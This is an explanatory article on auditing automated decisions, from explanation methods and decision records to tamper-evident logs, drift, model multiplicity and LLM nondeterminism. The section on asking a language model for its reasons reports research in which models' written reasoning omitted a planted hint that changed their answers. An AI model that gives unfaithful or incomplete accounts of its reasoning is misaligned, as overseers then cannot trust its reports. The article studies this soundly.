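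An explanation can conflict with common sense. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that a lender would have approved an applicant if she had earned one dollar more a year. She objects that two people who are so similar should get the same decision. If she is right, the model is wrong about either her or the imaginary applicant who earns a dollar more. The error could be the imaginary applicant's approval, in which case the lender was right to refuse the real one.

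LIME provides weaker evidence still. If it indicates that a higher income increases the risk of default, and this is false for people like her, then under certain conditions the model's probabilities must be inaccurate for some case similar to hers. The inaccuracy might be too small to change any decision. The researchers prove a similar result for Anchors, which looks for conditions that are enough to keep the model's decision the same in most similar cases. A conflict between those conditions and a correct rule of thumb can show that the decision in some similar case is wrong, but not that hers is.

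They give counterexamples for all three methods in which the explanation conflicts with a correct intuition but the decision is right. Since nearly every model makes errors somewhere, a lender could accept the applicant's evidence and still refuse to reconsider. The theorems do not cover SHAP or rule out that another method could do better. They also assume that people's intuitions are correct. A very high income might come with unstable self-employment, for example, so a model that treats it as a risk may not be wrong.

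Freiesleben and colleagues identify three other kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is proof that the model received false data. If the applicant shows that she missed only one payment, and the model outputs 0.17 when given the correct number, the lender would have to doubt its own model to defend the refusal. To run this check, the lender must still have the model and know what data the bureau sent.

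The second kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as which random numbers to start from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. If 100 such models had correct data about the applicant and 30 of them would approve her, then 30 are wrong if refusal is right, and 70 are wrong if approval is right. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her. This is a good reason for a person to look at her file, though it does not prove that she should get the loan.

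Finally, the applicant can supply information that the model did not use, for instance that she missed both payments while in hospital and has since returned to work. This may be the most persuasive evidence to a loan officer, but it is also the hardest to evaluate, because the lender usually has no model that includes it.

Another mistake is to treat an accurate explanation of a model as knowledge about people. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not show that the world works the way the model does. A lender may find that its model relies on missed payments and predicts defaults well. The lender would still need other evidence to conclude that missing payments causes people to default, since both could result from losing a job.

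### Asking a language model for its reasons

When a language model makes or recommends a decision, the operator can ask it for reasons. The answer is often clear and plausible, but it is more text generated by the model, and it may not match what produced the decision.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning includes what caused its answer is to plant a cause and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but they show that a model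 can write out detailed reasoning and leave out what changed its answer.

A stated reason can also be true and still mislead. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a default probability above 0.20 and everyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 45 percent, and an applicant exceeds both limits. If the letter mentions only her debts, the reason it gives is correct, but she could pay them off and still be refused. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies this problem in language models' explanations of denied requests. It notes that tests of whether each stated factor was necessary fail in such cases. Removing either reason alone would not have changed the outcome, so each scores zero for necessity, although together they fully explain the refusal.

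Such omissions are hard to notice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites a 2026 benchmark, RGDT-Bench, on which evaluators detected incomplete justifications of rule-based decisions at close to chance. It finds that a strong evaluator does better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. This question is useful because an operator with clear rules can check the answer by applying the advice and rerunning the decision. Research on the standard reason codes that lenders send is mixed. One study found that the codes often name factors that could not alter the decision if changed, while another found that the codes helped people as often as counterfactuals did when a refusal had only one reason.

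*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods are weak for language models because training rewards good predictions without tying them to variables that people can inspect. Post-hoc methods may still succeed, but nothing guarantees it. The paper therefore favours building interpretability into the model from the start, which extends Rudin's argument from scorecards to language models.

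### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. One of its main techniques is to search for a circuit, a small part of the network that seems responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers then don't have to rely on what the model writes about itself, but they still have to choose how to search.

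Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much those choices matter. The study examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Mahale combined settings from published software, such as the search method and the measure of success, into 15,840 possible analyses, of which 7,561 found a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, describing where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

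Two randomly chosen analyses led to different explanations 73.2 percent of the time. The most common explanation, reached in 41.1 percent of the analyses, was that many components in the network's early layers produced the behaviour. The second most common, reached in 28.5 percent, was that a few components in the late layers produced it. Two competent analysts could therefore examine the same model with the same software and contradict each other.

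Stricter comparisons reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. When all analysts used the same measure of success, the statements still differed in 59.4 percent of pairs. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size by location alone, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed. The two circuits in the median pair shared only 4 percent of their connections, and knowing which examples one got right hardly helped to predict which the other would get right, so the circuits were not different descriptions of one mechanism.

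These figures come from one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models. The surviving analyses were also unbalanced, because just over half used the same measure of success. Circuits of a given size were more consistent than random selections of connections, so they contain some real information. But anyone who relies on a circuit to explain a decision should ask how many other reasonable analyses would have led to the same conclusion.

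## The records a decision must leave behind

The lender can check a refusal by rerunning the model with corrected data only if it knows which model it used and what the credit bureau sent. It needs a decision record, which is the stored inputs, versions, settings, outputs and human actions for one decision. The lender has to save most of this on the day of the decision, because bureaus correct their files, developers replace models and staff forget their reasons.

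### The record of the refused loan

| Field | Entry for the refused loan | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, with source and time of reading | Her application, and a bureau file read on March 3 at 10:14 | Whether the bureau sent false data |
| Computed features | Monthly income, and 2 missed payments | Whether the lender's own software miscounted |
| Versions of the model, code and written rules | Model 14, feature code 3.2, January credit policy | What to run again, and whom else a faulty version affected |
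| Output and threshold | 0.23, against a cut-off of 0.20 | Whether the lender applied the cut-off then in force |
| Explanation shown to staff | "Two missed payments" | Whether a misleading explanation influenced the loan officer |
| Human changes | None, or the officer's name, the old and new outcomes, and the reason | Whether the model or the officer decided |
| Message sent | The full text of the letter, and when it went out | What the applicant learned, and whether it was true |

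The lender needs to keep both the raw inputs and the features computed from them. A missed-payment count of 2 could come from a bureau file with two missed payments, or from a file with one missed payment and a blank month that the lender's software counted as missed. In the first case the bureau may have to correct its file, and in the second the lender has to fix its code.

The threshold is easy to overlook because it is a single number that rarely changes. But suppose the lender raises it to 0.25 in April. An investigator who compares an output of 0.23 from before the change with the current threshold would wrongly conclude that the model had approved the loan and that somebody overruled it.

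Recording when data was read matters most when a fault affects many people. Equifax's server used a wrong date for about three weeks in 2022. A lender that had stored when it received each score could have listed every applicant whose score might have been wrong as soon as it learned of the fault.

If the lender uses a language model, for example to summarise bank statements for the loan officer, it also needs to store the full prompt, including the standing instructions that the lender's software adds to every request. If the software looks up documents and inserts them into the prompt, the record should contain their text and not just a link, because someone may later edit the documents. The record should also include the sampling settings. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one, often at random. A setting called temperature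 controls how often it picks less probable pieces. Without these settings, an investigator cannot tell whether a strange summary was a rare output or typical of the model.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When a loan officer raises the complaint months later, the bank has to find out which model version and prompt template were live, which customers had access, and who approved the release. In many organisations, staff would have to search experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads for the answers. An agent needs a record of such details for every step it takes.

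Even a complete record cannot establish which training data shaped a decision. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, note that language models cannot trace what they write back to the texts they learned from. For models whose training they can monitor, Chen and colleagues log when the training program uses each example. At selected points, they also compare how that example and the contested case would each change the model's weights. If both would change the weights in a similar direction, the example probably supported the prediction. The method only estimates influence, and a lender has to set up the logging before training starts.

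### Why ordinary logs are not enough

Most organisations already keep logs, but engineers design them mainly to keep systems running. A typical entry might record that the model server answered a request in 40 milliseconds, but not what the request contained. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, calls the wider difficulty the "Fragmented Trace Problem". The software that runs the model, the software that applies written rules and the tools that monitor the servers each keep their own logs, and approvals and policies are usually stored elsewhere. Nothing requires these systems to use a common identifier for a decision.

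An investigator then has to match entries by time. If the lender's model server scores 20 applicants per second, and its clock may be up to half a second ahead of or behind the rule engine's, each refusal could match about 20 scores.

Developers also tend to log what helps them improve the model. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. All showed some concern for matters such as privacy, fairness or explainability, but their developers did not log measures of these, such as the SHAP values behind an explanation. Banks may do better than open-source projects because they have auditors to satisfy.

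The flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour, shows how long it can take to reconstruct events from separate records. Staff of the US securities and futures regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a preliminary report twelve days later (SEC, 2010). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the full findings to September 30, almost five months after the crash. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC said it had analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities on each exchange for each millisecond of the day.

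The regulators concluded that a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts triggered the flash crash. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the trader used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. A consolidated audit trail, which would follow orders across all the exchanges, was still a proposal when Daly commented on the findings in *The Telltale Trade*.

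A single audit trail would have saved the regulators much of the work of collecting and matching data, though nobody can say how many of the five months it would have saved. They also interviewed market participants, and a log of orders would not have explained why the trader chose an algorithm that ignored the price. The final report, published in 2010, was still incomplete because it did not identify Navinder Sarao, a London trader. In 2015, US authorities charged him with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that these had contributed to the crash.

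### What to record before and after the decision

The record of the refused loan contains the threshold of 0.20 but not the lender's reason for choosing it, which a court might also want to know. Cobbe and colleagues therefore propose "reviewability", which means keeping records of all four stages of the process.

In the first stage, commissioning, the lender would record why it wanted to automate, how it assessed the risks, and what it agreed with suppliers. During model building, it would record where the data came from, how it handled missing values, which proxies it chose, and what it tested. In the third stage, decision-making, it would record the fields in the table above, along with staff procedures and the consequences of each decision. Records from the last stage, investigation, would include audits and a log of who saw which records.

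Cobbe and colleagues think organisations often fail to keep such records because it does not occur to them that anyone will need them. They also warn against recording everything, since investigators might then not find what matters. Their test is whether information is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will have to judge the decision. The test is sensible, but it gives a great deal of discretion to the operator, who may later be accused of a mistake.

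Ojewale and colleagues leave less to discretion by putting human approvals in the same log as technical events. A manager who approves a model or waives a required test has to enter a reason and the scope of the permission. An investigator can then see whether the approval came before or after the release, but can't tell from the log whether one event caused another.

### Turning a record into an explanation

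A log lists events in order, whereas a provenance graph also links each result to what produced it. In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) describe a provenance graph they built for a simulated lender in a project with the ICO. They used a web standard, PROV, which has three kinds of node: things, such as an application or a score; activities, such as running the model; and agents, meaning the people, organisations or software responsible.

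In their published example, someone applies for a loan of 35,000, and the model estimates a 35 percent probability that the lender will have to write it off. The system approves applications below 20 percent, rejects those above 50 percent and sends the rest to a loan officer. This application goes to an officer with a recommendation to approve, but the officer rejects it. Anyone who follows the links back from the rejection reaches the officer, the recommendation, the credit history and the credit score, with the dates the lender obtained the last two. The graph also identifies the review policy, but it doesn't include the officer's reason for overriding the recommendation.

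To generate an explanation, the software extracts the part of the graph that bears on a question and fills in a sentence template. To answer whether a decision was fully automated, for example, it looks for an activity labelled as led by a person. The graph does not show the model's internal workings. Huynh and colleagues identified 13 types of question that applicants or the lender might ask, and their software answers eight. Of the other five, three concern fairness or bias, for which they found no agreed definitions, and two depend on human processes outside the software.

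The online demonstrator, hosted by Open Provenance, shows how an accurate record can still produce a confusing explanation. For one applicant, it lists the same six items, including job title and home ownership, both among the data the company considered and among the data it excluded. The lender may have received these data without giving them to the model, which would make both lists true in some sense. But an applicant could not tell from them whether renting counted against her. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the graph can show that data went into the model, but not whether they affected the result.

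### A common format

Solozobov found more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions, but no single format covered the model, the written rules, human oversight and the links between systems. The closest was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, a program that applies written rules. The log stores the input, the result and the version of the rules, but nothing about machine-learning models or human overrides.

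Solozobov's own format has six groups of fields, which cover the inputs, the logic, other systems involved, data quality and model confidence, human overrides, and timing. If a person overrides the system, the record is invalid unless it includes both outcomes, the person's role or pseudonym, and a reason. Nobody may edit a finished record, so if the lender learns in June that the bureau's file was wrong, it adds a new record linked to the old one.

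Only ten fields are compulsory for every decision:

- the version of the format, an identifier for the decision, and the level of detail;
- the type of decision, the type of logic and the outcome;
- whether a person overrode the system;
- the time, a sequence number, and hashes that make later changes detectable.

A record with only these fields would show that the lender refused a loan at 10:14 without an override. It would not include the two missed payments or the version of the model, so nobody could use it to test whether the refusal was a mistake. For high-risk systems, Solozobov recommends at least the middle of three levels of detail, which adds the inputs and information about the model. Even the fullest level has no standard field for the letter to the applicant, although a lender could add one.

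A format also cannot ensure that people fill it in properly. A loan officer who has to give a reason for 50 overrides a day may soon type "policy" every time. Solozobov accepts that records in the new format will gradually stop matching what people do, as other documentation does.

### Making changes to the record detectable

A lender's records may become evidence against it, so an applicant has reason to ask whether anyone has altered them. The usual safeguard is a hash chain, which relies on a hash function to turn any text into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

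In Ojewale and colleagues' version, the software hashes the first entry together with the word "GENESIS". It then hashes each later entry together with the previous entry's hash, so the hash for entry n is hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁). The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bureau file: one missed payment, one blank month | GENESIS | 7a1c |
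| 2 | Feature calculated: 2 missed payments | 7a1c | e902 |
| 3 | Output 0.23, loan refused | e902 | 4bd7 |

Here the lender's software has miscounted. Suppose an employee tries to blame the bureau by changing the first entry to "two missed payments":

1. An auditor recalculates the hash of the first entry and gets something other than 7a1c, which exposes the change.
2. If the employee has also replaced the stored hash of the first entry, it no longer matches the 7a1c in the second.
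3. If the employee has recalculated every hash from the first entry onwards, the chain is consistent again, but it no longer ends in 4bd7.

The third attempt fails only if someone outside the lender's control has a copy of 4bd7. Without that copy, the employee could also delete the last entry unnoticed, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. A hash chain that never leaves the lender's computers therefore offers little protection against tampering by the lender.

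Chen and colleagues solve this by regularly publishing a single hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. They compute the hash with a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one is left. To prove that an entry was among a million, the lender reveals only that entry and about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. The lender can therefore prove that the applicant's record is unchanged without showing her anyone else's.

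Neither method can prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the lender recorded everything. If the bureau attaches a stranger's missed payment to the applicant's file, the chain will preserve the error. Chen and colleagues point out that these techniques protect records but do not determine which events are recorded. An auditor can look for omissions by comparing the records with an independent count. If the lender's mailing contractor sent 10,000 decision letters and the lender has 9,940 records, 60 are missing.

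### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

Aviation has the best-known purpose-built recorders. An airliner's flight data recorder stores at least 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and a second device records sound in the cockpit. Regulators prescribe what the devices record, their cases can withstand a crash, and independent investigators read them. Investigators can therefore often establish what the aircraft and crew did even when nobody survives.

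A recorder can still lose evidence if it keeps too little. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the plane landed safely, but its voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody stopped it in time, and it recorded over the accident. Similarly, a lender that deletes its inputs after a month will have lost the evidence if an applicant complains after two months.

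Event data recorders in ordinary cars typically store about five seconds of speed, throttle and braking data before a crash. For automated lane-keeping, a United Nations regulation also requires the car to record when the system switches on or off and when it issues a takeover request to the driver, and the software version must be identifiable. These records can establish whether a person or the system was driving, but explaining why the system failed to recognise a cyclist would require the sensor data and the output of the recognition model.

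Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a recorder that stores, for each decision, what the robot detected and with which sensor, which actions it considered, and why it chose one. In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away, and the record includes the distance at which it would have slowed down instead, 2 metres or more. Temel reports that 98.1 percent of 500 simulated decisions were reconstructable, but a decision counted as reconstructable if the log contained an action, the alternatives and a reason. No investigator tried to work out from the log what had happened. Nobody has yet shown that the recorder works on a real robot.

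### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Temel's robot makes ten decisions per second and stores 2 to 5 kilobytes for each. For 100,000 robots running day and night, six months of records would take 31 to 78 petabytes, or several thousand large hard drives. Temel suggests keeping full details of every decision for 24 hours, and after that only of decisions the system has flagged.

A lender, however, can store a full record of every decision. Solozobov's fullest records are at most about 20 kilobytes each, so a million loan decisions would need at most about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Even if a language model's prompts and documents added a megabyte per decision, a single hard drive could hold a year's records. Keeping full details only for flagged decisions would also be a poor choice, because a refusal based on a stranger's missed payment looks routine until the applicant complains.

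Privacy is a better reason to limit what is recorded. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records could harm people if leaked, and might attract the interest of police or surveillance programmes. Ojewale and colleagues add that logs should not be used to monitor staff.

Solozobov suggests storing hashes of personal data instead of the data itself. The lender could then check whether a file someone produces is the one it used, but could not recover the file from the hash. This would help little if the bureau had since corrected its copy. Hashing may not protect privacy either, because a count of missed payments has only a few dozen plausible values. Anyone could hash each value and see which matches, unless the lender had mixed in a secret random value.

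Encryption is better for data that an investigator may need to read, and Solozobov recommends it. If the lender encrypts each applicant's data with a separate key, it can later make one applicant's data permanently unreadable by destroying her key, without breaking the hash chain. Nobody can then reconstruct the decision about her, so the lender should keep the key at least until her deadline to complain has passed and any legal retention period has ended.

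Trade secrets are a problem when the lender buys its model from a vendor. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property law protected it. They advise buyers to make sure they can audit their suppliers or compel them to provide information.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that vendors publish signed references to their private records, together with hashes of their models. Outsiders could not reconstruct a model from its hash. But if a lender stored the hash in an applicant's record when it refused her a loan, and a court later ordered the vendor to produce the model, an expert could check whether it was the one the lender had used.

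## Why rerunning a past decision can give a different result

An expert who has the lender's record and the right model can replay the decision by running it again and checking whether the result is the same. If the output is 0.23 again, she has good reason to trust the record. If the output is different, the data, the model or even the arithmetic may have changed since March, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the record or made a mistake.

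### When the data have changed

Suppose the credit bureau discovers in April that one of the applicant's two missed payments belongs to someone else, and corrects her file. In June, the lender reruns her application with a new copy of the file. The file now lists only one missed payment, so the model outputs 0.17 and approves the loan that the lender refused in March.

The lender can find out why the results differ by running the model with both versions of the file. The model outputs 0.23 with two missed payments, which confirms the record, and 0.17 with one, which shows that the stranger's missed payment decided the outcome. Someone who saw only the rerun's result might think that the model had malfunctioned in March or that a loan officer had overruled it.

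To do this, the lender needs the data as they stood at 10:14 on March 3. Many databases overwrite an old value when a new one arrives. Others store every version, with the dates between which each was current.

| Missed payments | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | January 20 | April 12 |
| 1 | April 12 | Still current |

A query for March 3 now returns 2, and a query for June returns 1. But the bureau owns this database, and it may not keep old versions or let the lender search them. Even the lender's own history can differ from what the model received. If the lender's software computes features overnight and the model reads them the next day, a correction that arrives at 9:00 will be in the database at 10:14 but not in the model's input. It is safer to store a copy of the values the model used.

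Organisations may have to delete the data they need to rerun a decision. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they may keep personal data only as long as their purposes require, and people can sometimes demand erasure. The regulation makes an exception for data needed to bring or defend legal claims, so a lender can justify keeping a refused application until the applicant's time to sue has run out. If a fault is discovered after that, the application may already have been deleted. Erasing past borrowers' data can also make it impossible to retrain the old model, so the lender should keep the finished model rather than rely on rebuilding it.

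The lender also has to keep an entry that it now knows to be false. This is reasonable in a record of what the model received, as long as the lender marks the entry as corrected and prevents staff from using it in new decisions.

### Drift

Drift is change over time in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome. It can change the result of a replay that recomputes the features, because some features depend on other people's data. If the lender's software replaces a missing income with the average for the last 10,000 applicants, the same application form can produce a different income in June than it did in March. Drift has no effect on a replay that uses the stored features and the old model. More often, drift interferes with replay indirectly, by giving the lender a reason to replace its model.

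Credit scorers often measure drift with the population stability index, or PSI. They divide applicants into bins, for example by income, and compare each bin's share of applicants when they built the model (e, for expected) with its share now (a, for actual):

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose half of all applicants earned less than $3,000 a month when the lender trained its model, and 70 percent do now.

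| Monthly income | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $3,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
| $3,000 or more | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |

The products sum to a PSI of about 0.17. None of them can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign, so growth in one bin can't cancel shrinkage in another. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift, so this lender should look into the cause but need not replace its model yet.

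These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and they ignore sample size. If the original sample was large, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly one less than the number of bins, divided by the number of recent applicants. With ten bins and 100 recent applicants, that is 0.09. Pan and colleagues add that data from a running system are often not independent, which undermines standard statistical tests for change. For example, an advertising campaign might bring the lender several hundred similar applicants in one week.

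The PSI can also be zero when something important has changed. In a recession, applicants might have the same incomes and missed payments as before but default far more often. Two inputs can also occur together more often while the overall shares of each stay the same. If half of all applicants have low incomes and half have missed payments, both indices stay at zero even if the two halves used to overlap only partly and are now the same people. If the top bin is "two or more missed payments", a rise from two to five doesn't change the index either.

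The lender has to compare its predictions with whether borrowers repaid to detect a change in how inputs relate to defaults. Those outcomes can take a year or more to emerge, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### When decisions shape the data

A lender trains its next model on the applicants it accepts, which can distort what that model learns. Suppose 1,000 people with two missed payments apply, and 230 of them would default. The model rejects them all, but loan officers overrule it for 50 people with very secure jobs, of whom only 5 default. If the lender retrains its model on these loans without including job data, the default rate for people with two missed payments will appear to be 10 percent, when it is actually 23 percent.

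The new model might therefore approve the refused applicant. That approval would not be evidence of whether the refusal in March was right, because the new model is wrong about people like her.

Feedback can also make a refusal appear correct. An applicant who can't get a loan at a normal rate may borrow at a much higher one and fall behind on the payments. Her credit file then looks worse, partly because of the refusal, and a later model will give her a higher default probability.

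One remedy is for the lender to approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. This lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Of 100 borrowers with a default probability of 0.23, about 77 will repay and 23 will default, so the lender loses the profit on about 15 good loans (77 − 4 × 23 = −15). That is a modest price for unbiased data, but the cost rises quickly for riskier applicants, some of whom would end up with debts they can't repay. Random approvals may be unacceptable in other fields, such as bail.

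### When the model has changed

If the lender replaces model 14 with model 15, it can still replay old decisions only if it has kept model 14. This is easy for the logistic regression in the example, which has only two weights and a constant. A large neural network may take up hundreds of gigabytes, but storing it is still affordable. The lender also has to keep the code that computes the features and the exact versions of the software libraries, since a new version might treat a blank month differently.

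A lender that uses a vendor's language model has less control over which version it runs. Vendors often offer a general name that always refers to their current model, along with dated names for fixed versions. If the lender uses the general name, the vendor can switch models between two loan applications, and the lender's log will show the same name for both. A dated name prevents this, but once the vendor withdraws that version, nobody outside the vendor can run it.

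The lender could negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to keep withdrawn models and run them on request, though this would be little help if the vendor went out of business. Or it could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, if one is good enough for the task.

### Equally good models that disagree

A retrained model may not reproduce a lost model's decision, even if it is just as accurate, because equally accurate models can disagree about an applicant. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 models would approve her. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) illustrates it with credit scores. Because training involves chance, each person has a range of possible scores, and the lender happens to use one of them.

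Retraining a logistic regression model on the same data usually gives the same result, because one set of weights fits the data best and training will find it. Neural networks start from random weights and can end up with many different final weights. Some organisations also add random noise during training to protect the privacy of the people in the data. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) shows that a person's outcome can then depend on the random seed, the number that determines the noise, even if there would be only one best model without the noise.

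Small changes in the training data can also have large effects. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes two models that predicted admission to a selective US university. One was trained on a single year of applications, and the other on that year and the year before. Their AUCs on test data from the later year were 0.869 and 0.878, but the two models placed 73.2 percent of 19,545 new applicants in different tenths of the scale.

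This figure overstates how often the models would have led to different decisions, because it counts a move from the fourth tenth to the fifth as a disagreement, even though the university admitted only 5.4 percent of applicants. Admissions officers also made every final decision. They saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, so that the researchers could measure whether a higher score improved an applicant's chances. According to the study, the result fits a pattern in earlier field research, where scores often affect real decisions less than the models' behaviour would suggest.

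Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, isolated the role of chance by training medical image classifiers in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In the main experiments, only two of the 1,000 models were statistically distinguishable from the best in their set. Yet the share of images on which models in a set disagreed ranged from 1.2 percent for one type of blood-cell classifier to 50 percent for one type of breast-ultrasound classifier.

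Such rates depend heavily on definitions. An image counts as unstable if even one model out of 50 classifies it differently from the rest. Models can also count as "equally valid" only because the test was too small to find a difference, since accuracy varied by up to 16 percent within one set of breast-ultrasound models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the overlap between good models' predictions matters, not the number of such models, and that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case analyses suggest.

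Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that is a better guide for a lender. Under certain conditions, including good calibration, two independently trained models disagree about as often as either one is wrong. If each of the lender's models misjudges 5 percent of applicants, two versions would disagree on roughly 500 applicants in 10,000.

Credit scorers have long known about this problem. *Comment*, a 2006 discussion of credit-scoring methods, says that they tend to avoid modelling choices where a small change leads to a very different model. Lenders can also measure how much comparable models disagree about a person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "conflict ratio", the share of these models that disagree with the majority. The ratio is 0.30 for the applicant whom 30 of 100 models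 would approve, and it cannot exceed 0.50.

To find comparable models, Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend varying the training data as well as the random settings. In a simulation where half the cases were true toss-ups, models trained on identical data missed much of the disagreement between models, while 200 models trained on random resamples of the data found most of it. But their definition of comparable is generous. In a test on US employment data, they included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was 77.6 percent accurate. A lender could reasonably object that a model with 68 percent accuracy is no substitute for one with 78 percent.

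A low conflict ratio doesn't make a decision correct, because all the models may share the same error. The ratio also can't replace a lost model. If 70 of 100 retrained models refuse the applicant, her case was close, but this doesn't show what model 14 did with her data in March.

### Randomness in language models

Language models can give different answers even when neither the data nor the model has changed. One reason is the random sampling that the temperature setting controls.

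In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured how rerunning a model can affect job applicants. They had four models score the same 572 CVs in seven runs, labelled each CV as a fit or not, and drew up shortlists of five for each job. Two of the models, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which output probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

| Model | Labels that differed from the CV's usual label | Usual shortlist members missing from a run's shortlist |
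|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, about one of the five candidates on each shortlist would have lost their place in a typical rerun. Part of this instability comes from tied scores at the cut-off, which are more common with the GPT models because they score more coarsely. A recruiter could try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable piece of text. But the GPT-6 models accept only the default temperature when their reasoning mode is on.

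### When the arithmetic differs

Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same text every time, because computers round the results of their calculations, and the order of the calculations can change the rounded result. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds so many numbers that the order still makes a slight difference.

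This difference rarely matters, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher. Each later word depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the text may then change as well. The loan model in the example is much less vulnerable because its calculation is short and a rounding difference could reverse a decision only if the output was almost exactly 0.20.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order of additions varies mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many engineers had thought the order varied because a graphics processor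 (GPU) has many cores that work at once and finish at unpredictable times, but repeating a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

The lab gave a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the routines so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. When it ran the prompt another 1,000 times, all the texts were identical.

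Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, but the variation can also affect whether an answer is right. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 percent. Such variation also makes silent updates harder to detect. If a lender sends its vendor the same test questions every day, a few changed answers may be due only to server load.

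### What identical results cost

Batch invariance originally made models much slower. In the lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the new routines and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent after engineers added batch invariance to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. LMSYS recommended the feature mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

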